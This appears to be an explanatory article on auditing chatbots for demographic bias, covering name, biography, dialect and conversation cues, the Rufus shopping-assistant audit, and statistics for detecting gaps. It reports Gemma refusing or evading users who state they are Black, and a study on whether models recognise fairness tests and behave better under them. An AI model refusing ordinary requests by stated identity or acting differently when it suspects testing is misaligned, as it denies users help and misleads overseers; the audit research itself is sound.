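Eloundou and colleagues took real requests to ChatGPT and generated new answers, changing only the user's first name. A language model sorted about 11.4 million requests by topic, and roughly 30% of them fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as debugging code or writing a cover letter. The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user typed next.

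To compare genders, they used 15 women's and 15 men's names, each common in the United States and given to one sex more than 98% of the time. Another 320 names covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men. They compared racial or ethnic groups within the same gender, for example a Black woman's name with a white woman's. For each request they drew two names at random from each group, so a quirk of one name mattered less than in a test that compares only Emily with Lakisha.

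GPT-4o rated the quality of answers to 100,000 random requests, scoring them from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The average scores for women's and men's names differed by less than 0.1%, and those for any two races by at most 0.15%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This reassuring result comes from only one model, GPT-4o-mini, while the six-model comparison was about stereotypes. It also depends on how accurately GPT-4o identifies worse answers. And an average over all requests can hide a problem in a few. If 1% of requests drew answers that were 5% worse for women, the overall average would fall by only 0.05%.

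The rate of harmful stereotypes can depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o read pairs of answers without being told which user had received which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. The researchers took the share of pairs in which the actual assignment fit a stereotype and subtracted the share in which the reverse would have, because chance alone produces both equally often. The net rate was below 0.1% of pairs for random requests. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

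The team also tested four models as they were before the last stage of training, on a selection of tasks. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common as in the finished models. This makes the finished models' low rates more believable, because it shows that the method can detect stereotypes when they are more common. The team did not report a similar check for its quality scores.

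Style also differed slightly. Answers to users with women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, and answers to users with men's names more often included extra context. People often disagreed with GPT-4o about which answer was simpler, so most users probably wouldn't notice the difference.

### Why both studies can be right

The biography study suggests that chatbots treat some people worse and the name study suggests that they don't, but the two examined different traits. In the name study, OpenAI's researchers tested gender and race. In the biography study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues mainly tested education, English proficiency and nationality.

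The studies also gave the models the information in different ways. ChatGPT passes a user's profile to the model in a message that describes the profile as irrelevant to "99% of requests" and tells the model to mention it only when a request directly relates to it. Eloundou and colleagues kept that message in their tests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put the biography directly before the question and deliberately gave no instruction about it. When someone describes their life and then asks a question, a reader may reasonably assume that the description should affect the answer.

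The requests also differed, since everyday chats include many that almost any model handles well, while TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that models tend to repeat. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the questions designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

The studies agree where they overlap, which is on how OpenAI's models respond to men's and women's names. Poole-Dayan and colleagues made a male and a female version of each real biography by changing only the name. GPT-4's average accuracy for the two versions differed by less than half a point on both sets of questions. Claude scored about 2 points lower with the women's names on TruthfulQA, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI tested only its own models, so it could not have found this difference in Claude.

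OpenAI's researchers published the wording of the profile message so that outsiders could run similar tests. Putting the biographies from the other study into that message would show how much protection the instruction gives. The biography study shows what a model can do when it has a striking description of the user. In the name study, which tested something close to the real product, a first name made little measurable difference to the average answer.

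### Dialect and Amazon's shopping assistant

Researchers can change the user's name or biography without changing the request, but changing the dialect also changes the request's wording. A model may therefore do worse with a dialect either because it responds differently to the kind of person who writes that way or because it misinterprets the sentence.

Harvey and colleagues tested this on Rufus by entering prompts by hand in Amazon's app. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking. A rule-based tool, built on linguists' records of English dialects, turned each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. With the standard English originals, this made six varieties. The researchers also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.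 They cleared the chat history after every query and didn't repeat prompts, because Rufus consistently gave the same response.

The researchers checked whether each of Rufus's answers was incorrect or unsure, for example because it asked for more details. Answers were incorrect significantly more often for African American, Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English, and unsure significantly more often for Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers reported no significant increase in either fault for Appalachian or Chicano English, but the tool had left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged. Typing errors widened the differences. Rufus could often interpret a misspelled question in standard English, but was less able to when the question was also in a minority dialect.

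Rufus failed far more often when a question left out the verb "to be". When shoppers on a product page ask "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus should look at that page. It answered such questions incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the prompt dropped the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%), ignoring the question and searching for other products. Leaving out the verb is a regular part of African American and Singaporean English. It is not common in Indian English, so something else must explain the extra errors in that dialect.

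This result could occur without Rufus inferring anyone's race. A standard English speaker who typed the same words in a hurry would presumably get the same useless search. But people whose dialect regularly drops the verb would encounter the failure far more often, and the researchers expect that training Rufus to handle the pattern could greatly improve its service to them.

The 69% is a rough figure because it comes from variations on a small set of questions. Because software produced the dialect, Harvey and colleagues say such an audit shows bias against text written in African American or Singaporean English, not against Black Americans or Singaporeans. Speakers of these dialects may write differently when they shop. The researchers would have preferred to collect prompts from speakers, but this takes time and money that outside auditors often lack.

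A fix for one cue may not work for another. Removing irrelevant identity details from a request, as Zhang and colleagues did, could protect someone who describes themselves before asking a science question. It wouldn't help the shopper asking about the jacket, who stated no identity. In that case, the software would first have to understand the question.

### Earlier conversation as the cue

Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations that 1,396 people had held with various chatbots and placed each full conversation before a new question. The people had reported their gender, age, ethnicity and other traits. The new questions were worded identically for every person and concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, a politically charged fact or a suitable starting salary.

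Every question except the salary ones had a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers could read the probability that the model gave to "yes" instead of sampling many answers and counting the yeses. This removes the randomness in how the model picks words. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In some of the five areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. At the study's significance threshold, chance alone would produce a difference on about 5%. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for benefits, although the stated facts were the same. They were also less likely to advise older people to seek medical attention. Both recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users, though the largest average difference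 was just over $400.

These results show that the models were inconsistent, but not necessarily that they gave anyone worse help, because the researchers did not score whether answers were correct. If a model more often tells one group to see a doctor, that advice may be safer or needlessly alarming, depending on the symptom. On legal questions, the groups that received more favorable answers from one of the two models tended to receive less favorable answers from the other.

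The figure of more than half would probably be lower for ordinary questions. The researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, and a small influence can change an uncertain answer.

An earlier conversation also reveals the user's interests and opinions, and some people may have said outright who they were. Unlike the names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, these conversations were not assigned at random. If older participants more often expressed conservative views, for example, a model might echo those views without inferring anyone's age. The statistical analysis accounted for the type of conversation but could not separate all of these influences. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about Black Americans.

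The design is less controlled but more realistic, because it avoids invented caricatures of users and many people do ask a new question at the end of an unrelated chat. It gives good evidence that what a user has already written can change a factual answer, but weaker evidence that the user's race or gender is the reason.

### Financial advice in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, October 2026) reports some of the largest differences. The audit collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to a fixed request for financial advice from invented users who varied in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence. The model also had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings, both now and after following the advice.

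In the prompts that did not mention caste or district, GPT-4o estimated that men started with 60.1% more wealth than women, an average of ₹264,700 against ₹165,400. The medians were ₹27,000 and ₹25,000, a gap of only 8%. The averages were much higher because a minority of users, many of them old, received very large estimates. The average estimate was about ₹700,000 for 70-year-olds and about ₹14,000 for 25-year-olds. After the advice, the gap between the medians grew to 20%, with ₹120,000 for men and ₹100,000 for women.

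When the prompts named the user's district, the average starting gap fell to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it has no information about place. But the district prompts covered only young adults, while the other prompts covered people up to age 70. The gender gap was widest among the oldest, so leaving out older people would have narrowed it even if naming the district had no effect.

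The model also predicted that members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two official Indian categories for groups with a long history of exclusion, would end up with over ₹110,000 less on average than people in the "General" category. It treated users whose caste was not stated much like those in the General category.

None of these estimates can be checked against a right answer, because the people do not exist. Men in India earn more than women on average, so a lower guess for a woman might accurately reflect the statistics. The advice is better evidence of unequal service. In a language model's comparison of the replies, men more often received suggestions about investing and starting a business, while women more often received ones about cautious saving, self-help groups and basic financial literacy. A human reviewer checked 200 of these assessments and agreed with 97% of them.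 However, a simple count of financial keywords showed little difference in the topics covered.

Mahajan also sent each prompt only once, so the study doesn't measure how much replies to the same prompt vary. Paired replies to men and women had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale where identical wording scores 1. Two replies to the same woman might be no more alike, so the similarity score alone can't show that gender changed the text. With thousands of prompts, though, a consistent difference in the estimates is unlikely to be chance.

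Other work suggests that the gap in the advice itself may be smaller. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a study by the economists Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson, who asked 33 language models how to invest. On average, the share that the models recommended putting into equities differed by 1.8 percentage points between women and men. This figure is easier to interpret than a guess at someone's wealth because it measures the advice a user would receive.

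### Old models in new studies

An audit published in 2026 may have tested older models. Mahajan tested GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 for their tests of user identity. Both models were released in 2024. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* used the same version of GPT-4 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues had tested nearly two years earlier. That version refused none of the career questions from any of the eight stated identities, consistent with its near-zero refusal rate in the earlier study. The later study did not include Claude 3 Opus, the model that did refuse questions in the earlier one.

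The closest thing to a repeat on a more recent model is the "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the company's safety testing of the model. OpenAI ran this check on its own product, so it is not an independent audit. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the biography experiment or the Rufus audit on current systems. The 10.9% refusal rate therefore describes only Claude 3 Opus, not today's chatbots.

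The biography experiment would be easy to repeat, since both sets of questions are public and the paper includes the prompts. A repeat would also need harder questions, because GPT-4 already answered 96% of the SciQ questions correctly in 2024, and a cue is most likely to change an answer when the model is unsure of it.

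## Why do similar audits reach different verdicts?

Two auditors can test the same model for the same bias and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. They may signal the user's identity differently or ask the model for a different kind of answer. Several studies published in 2026 deliberately varied these choices.

### One group, four cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. The right answers did not depend on the user's race or gender.

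The researchers signaled that a user was Black in four ways. They put a first name in a line of stored memory, stated "User is a Black male" in the same kind of line, placed a Black American's earlier conversation before the request, or rewrote the request in African American English. For each request, they measured how far the cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave with no cue. They then calculated how strongly these changes correlated between cues. A correlation of 1 means two cues changed the answers in the same pattern across requests, and a correlation near 0 means knowing the effect of one cue is almost no help in predicting the effect of the other.

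| Cues compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from one list and names from another | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The name lists barely overlapped, so an auditor who repeats a name test with new names will probably get the same result. Name-test results are weak evidence of how the same model would perform on a dialect test.

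The kind of cue changed the answers more than the group it signaled. Answers for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 under the same cue, while answers for the same group under different cues had a correlation of only 0.66. Some of this is expected, because adding a memory line changes the prompt whichever name it contains, just as adding any biography lowered Llama's exam scores in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment.

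Comparing Black with white users under the same cue mostly removes that shared effect, but the choice of cue still mattered. For each of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Tonneau and colleagues took the direction of bias that most cues agreed on. A single cue pointed the other way 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave opposite results that chance could not easily explain. With so many prompts, however, even a tiny difference can be hard to explain by chance, and results for Black and white users were usually close to equal when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation.

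### Why the cues disagree

The researchers found two causes. One is that models recognize some cues much more readily than others. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect. The rate was between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list, and under 2% from earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary about $1,200 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white, while the race that the cue was meant to signal had no significant effect of its own. An audit that uses earlier conversations may therefore find no racial gap simply because the model has not inferred the user's race.

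The other cause is that cues change the text in ways unrelated to identity. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read and dialect made them easier, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other models' answers, so it must have been reacting to the wording.

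Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of Kearney and colleagues' experiment, in which a real conversation preceded each question. They found that the conversation's topic also matters, and that it predicted the advice better than the person's demographics did. For example, people who had been discussing a job search got different salary recommendations than people who had been discussing travel.

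Where groups did differ significantly, the salary gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions in 50. Individual conversations could move the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

Kearney and colleagues found differences on many questions, which sounds far more serious, but they measured the probability of "yes", while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely word. If a cue raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 65%, the first method detects a change and the second records "yes" both times. In a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, that shift would change the answer for about one user in twenty. Both measurements can be correct, and an auditor has to say which one a claim of bias is based on.

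### Saying who you are

The position of a cue also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, collecting 10.5 million responses. It tested for differences by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks, for 24 combinations in all. A name in the system prompt, where developers put a chatbot's standing instructions, produced significant differences in only one combination. A real earlier conversation did so in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's own message in 20. On two tasks, the difference between Black and white users went in opposite directions for conversations and explicit statements.

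This supports the idea that Eloundou and colleagues and Poole-Dayan and colleagues got different results partly because they put the cue in different places. Eloundou and colleagues put it in a profile message, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues put it directly before the question.

Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, much higher than the figures in the table above, because they correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. For example, a symptom that calls for a doctor does so whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the no-cue answer, which leaves only what the cue changed.

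*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared stated identity with dialect. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, were asked to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. Others omitted this statement and phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

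Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, while Qwen never refused. When the prompts signalled race through dialect instead of stating it, Gemma's gap fell to 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Nearly 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable reply to half a sentence. Out of about 2,200 prompts for each kind of user, Gemma evaded 630 from users who said they were Black, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Leaving out the biography therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and African American English did slightly worse than standard English. Singaporean English did better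 than either, with 16 evasions.

The experiment is good evidence that stating an identity can leave a user without an answer. It is weaker evidence about dialect speakers, because a single scripted instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", represented all of African American English. The sentence to be completed was also still in standard English. In the Rufus audit, the question itself was in dialect, so the chatbot could misread it.

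### What a cue carries with it

A name can suggest age and social class as well as race or gender. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked what their names conveyed and found that perceived social class varied with the intended race. If a model gives worse answers to users whose names suggest a particular race, it may be responding to class, race or both. Using several names for each group doesn't separate the two effects if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower income.

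Changing the dialect can alter even more, as happened when crowdworkers rewrote a widely used set of African American English tweets in standard English. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models the original and rewritten tweets and asked about the people who wrote them. The models associated the African American English versions with negative adjectives, lower-prestige jobs and crime.

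Harvey and colleagues argue that the pairs cannot show that dialect was the reason. Besides the difference in swearing, the instructions required crowdworkers to spell out abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Some also removed contractions without being told to. A model might judge people who write casual tweets more harshly than people who write formal ones, whatever the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues may still be right, but either dialect or formality could explain their result.

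Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing with other people's tweets from the original collection, since these are probably about as informal. However, those tweets would be about different things, so the texts being compared would no longer match in meaning.

### Three sources of dialect

Multi-VALUE, the rule-based tool that Harvey and colleagues used on Rufus, draws on a database that records how common 235 grammatical features are in different varieties of English. It inserts these features into a request at set rates, which takes little effort, is repeatable and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. Its developers asked speakers of several dialects, including African American and Indian English, to check that the results were grammatical.

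A grammatical sentence may still be one that nobody would write. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists, or panels of native speakers where they could find no linguist, to rate the database's features for national varieties such as Irish, Indian and Nigerian English. The ratings matched the database for only 34% of features. The researchers also found that applying the database's rules directly produced exaggerated and often antiquated text. The database leaves out vocabulary and spelling, so no rule based on it would turn an American's "linen closet" into an Irish person's "hot press". The study did not test African American English, so the size of the problem there is less clear.

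Conversion can also fail outright. *EnDive* (2025) reports that Multi-VALUE's success rate varied with the dialect and the set of questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that speakers of different dialects may also differ in typing errors and capitalization, which grammatical rules don't cover.

An auditor could have a language model write the dialect instead. Harvey and colleagues advise against this because models tend to exaggerate dialects and imitate groups as outsiders would, but the evidence is mixed. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated model-written African American English roughly on par with human-written text on many measures. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used the dialect's grammatical features less often than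 human writers did but filled the text with stereotyped content. Models may therefore caricature speakers more through subject matter than through grammar. If so, having a model rewrite a fixed request in the dialect is safer than having it invent a speaker. Tonneau and colleagues had a model rewrite fixed requests and a native speaker review the results.

Text from real speakers is the most realistic, but people who write their own requests also choose their own topics, so the auditor can no longer compare answers to the same requests. Asking speakers to rephrase a fixed set of requests solves this. Oh and colleagues consider this approach effective but too expensive on a large scale. A smaller sample could still show whether a gap found with converted text also appears when speakers word the requests themselves.

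### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The kind of answer an auditor asks for can affect the verdict as much as the cue does. The clearest tests come from studies in which a model judges people. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked several appeals by priority, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, and Black claimants placed about the same as white claimants.

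The models also divided $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. When the appeals told different stories, with names balanced across the stories, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. An auditor could therefore report a bias in favor of minorities, a bias against them or no bias, depending on the task. All of these effects were small. By comparison, claimants whose hardship had an outside cause got $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves.

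In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

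The two studies conflict less than this suggests. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants, a difference in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large. Morla and colleagues, who wrote the applications that Vohra and Ravikiran reused, had scored candidates from 0 to 100. Differences between groups were significant in four of their 34 tests, and each time white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group. That would be roughly 0.06 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. All three studies may have measured the same slight tendency, which was statistically significant in some designs but not in others.

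The ranking tasks also had different rules on ties. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them, whereas Lukk asked for a strict order. A model that must rank identical appeals without ties may fall back on the order in which they appear.

That order had a measurable effect even when the applications differed. The first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than demographic traits, but it mattered about as much as any of them. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

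Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side test of different instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop by 0.32 points, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

### Tests that models recognize

If a model recognizes a fairness test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request had been for. Without any hint, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when its four applications differed only in names that signaled race, but only 2% of the time when the applications had different contents.

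The models also called the request a fairness test 89% of the time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. They ranked otherwise identical applications equally every time, whether the difference was race or a hobby. This undercuts the idea that models hide a racial preference when they notice a test. Four copies of one application look artificial, and a tie is the correct answer, so such a test can't show how a model treats people whose applications differ in other ways.

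The way the researchers asked also mattered here. When they offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, models chose it for 70% of the requests that concealed a racial comparison, but also for 74% of similar requests without one.

Much of this matters less in audits of how chatbots treat their users. A paired-prompt audit normally sends each version of a request separately, so the model never sees two names side by side and their order can't affect its answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request with a single application, none identified it as a fairness test without being asked. An exam question that follows a paragraph about the user's race and schooling may look more like a test, and an auditor can check by asking the model what the prompt was for.

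An audit could find the same models biased or fair depending on which task it uses. In Weeber and colleagues' study, significant differences between groups appeared in 11 of 18 comparisons when models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, but in only three when they answered yes-or-no political questions and three when they wrote about political issues.

### Does it matter which cue caused the harm?

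When Rufus misreads a shopper's question because the question lacks the verb "is", the shopper is harmed by the worse service, whether or not the software has any representation of race.

Leaving out the verb raised Rufus's failure rate on product-page questions by 63 percentage points. This doesn't justify the broader claim that Rufus serves Black users worse, because that also depends on how often people leave out the verb. If one group left it out in 10% of such questions and another in 1%, the first group's failure rate would be 0.09 × 63 = 5.7 points higher. If both groups left it out equally often, there would be no gap, though everyone who did so would still get worse answers.

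The same reasoning applies to stated identity, since few people state their race before asking a question. Tonneau and colleagues call for better evidence on how people reveal who they are in real conversations.

### Building a more reliable audit

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users send and reporting the result for each, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average. They also advise checking beforehand what each cue conveys. An auditor can ask the model to guess the user's group, and compare the prompts for length, readability and tone. If the model can't identify the group and the gap varies with readability, the auditor should report a problem with how the model handles certain writing rather than a reaction to race.

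Vohra and Ravikiran add that an audit should use several formats and confirm that every group appears with the same material. They also recommend planting a disparity of known size in the data to see whether the analysis finds it. In the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48 from a planted disparity of 0.50 and 0.19 from one of 0.25, but they could not reliably distinguish the results for 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The effects in dispute were about that small, so the planted disparities alone could not rule them out. The researchers used equivalence tests for that, which ruled them out for the hiring rankings but not for lending or triage.

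An audit of answers to users could do the same. In the example of the traveler with an aching calf, the auditor could delete the emergency warning signs from a random 10% of the answers to one group, then have all the answers scored as usual. If the scores showed no gap between the groups, finding no gap in the original answers would be little reassurance.

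## When is a gap between groups larger than noise?

Two groups of users will almost never get exactly the same average score, even from a system that treats them identically. An auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce, and how many answers it takes to detect a real gap.

### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of requests correctly for one group and 77% for another. An auditor who wants to detect this gap has to fix two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a gap when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap of the given size if it exists. If each group has its own set of requests, the number needed per group is:

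n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and δ is the gap between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The audit needs about 2,940 requests per group, or 5,880 answers. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many, because the formula squares the gap.

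A paired-prompt audit sends the same requests for both groups, and this saves a lot of work. When both versions of a request succeed, or both fail, the pair shows no difference. Suppose 10% of pairs disagree, with the first group doing better in 6.5% and the second in 3.5%. The variance of the difference is then about 0.10 instead of 0.337:

n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 pairs

In 870 pairs the auditor would expect about 87 disagreements, split 57 to 30.

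Pairing helps because it cancels out differences in difficulty between requests. If the two groups' answers came from unrelated requests, one would be right and the other wrong about 34% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of the difference between two models that answer the same questions as Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the same formula applies to one model that sees two cues. The more closely the two scores rise and fall together from question to question, the smaller this variance is and the fewer questions the comparison needs.

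The same formulas can also be used to calculate an audit's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest gap an audit of that size would probably find. With 30 unpaired requests per group and success rates near 80%, the minimum detectable effect is about 29 percentage points, so an audit this small could easily miss a gap that would matter a great deal to users.

### Fifty cases run a hundred times

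An auditor with 50 test cases could run each one 100 times and report 5,000 results. Those results are much weaker evidence than results from 5,000 different cases, because a model may treat two groups differently on one request and identically on another, as in the "ECE" example.

Miller's formulas separate the two sources of uncertainty. With n cases and K answers per case for each group, the variance of the average gap is (ω² + 2σ²/K) / n. Here ω² measures how much the true gap varies from case to case, and σ² measures how much a single answer varies by chance. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases (ω² = 0.04) and σ² is 0.15:

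| Cases | Answers per case, each group | Answers per group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.6 points |

An auditor who treated the 50 cases as 5,000 would report a margin of ±1.6 points, but the real margin is ±5.7. Repeating the same 50 cases any number of times would not bring the real margin below ±5.5.

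Later studies seem to disagree about whether repetition is worthwhile. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated models' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, for different wordings of the prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found repetition much more useful. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing cut this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers cut it to between 2 and 4.

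The two results are consistent. Messing was estimating a score, and most of the uncertainty came from which questions were on the exam. Wang was estimating a difference on shared questions, where pairing had already removed much of the effect of difficulty, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from randomness in the answers. Repeating runs is therefore useful in a paired audit that is short of cases. If a new case costs no more than another run of an old one, the new case is better because it reduces both kinds of uncertainty.

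Other groupings cause the same problem. Miller reports on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, tripled once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes data from a study of racial gaps in speech recognition. The 4,282 recordings came from only 105 people. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged the results for each person, though the separate effects remained.

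### How often a model disagrees with itself

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the cue changes. To interpret it, readers also need the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. If a model gives a good answer 90% of the time, 18% of repeated pairs will contain one good answer and one bad one, as calculated earlier, so an unbiased model would have a flip rate of 18%.

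In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents change their clinical decisions about invented patients when a case is rerun with nothing changed. They ran each of 16 cases ten times and compared every run with every other. Their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons. This floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's maker nor its size predicted its floor. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each model and each kind of decision.

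Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can reduce the noise floor. At a temperature of zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave consistent answers to repeated questions. Answers from a model accessed over the internet still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Lowering the temperature also changes what the audit measures. If a cue moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, users of the ordinary product will barely notice, but at zero temperature the answer flips every time.

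A flip rate close to the floor does not show that a model is fair. For a yes-or-no outcome, Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that:

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' floors + δ²

In the earlier example, a biased model gives men a good answer 90% of the time and women 80%. The floors are 18% for men and 32% for women, with an average of 25%. The flip rate is 26%, so a bias of 10 percentage points raises it only one point above the average floor. An auditor who measured the floor only with women's names would find a flip rate 6 points below it and might conclude there was nothing to investigate.

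The direction of the changes is much more informative, since counting how much more often women get the worse answer than men do recovers the full 10 points. McNemar's test drops the pairs that agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. It needs only one answer per group for each case. However, opposite biases can cancel out, for example if women get worse answers about money and men get worse answers about health.

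### The pain-treatment audit

Doctors in the United States have tended to give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to white patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. Their prompts give the patient's identity and put the model in the role of physician, so the results don't show how well chatbots serve users of different races. The paper is useful here because it reports nearly everything needed to judge a finding of no difference.

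Young and Matthews ran two studies. In the first, they gave six cases of acute pain to four models that anyone can download. In the second, they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, which differed in settings such as whether reasoning was on or off. All 24 configurations answered the same six cases, and 17 of those configurations also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patient identities: a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The prompt either stated the identity or suggested it through a name. For each case, Young and Matthews compared the answers for each of the other seven identities with those for the White man. They recorded the model's rating of the pain's severity, from 0 to 10, and whether it would prescribe an opioid. For the 50 cases, they also recorded whether it chose the low or the high dose.

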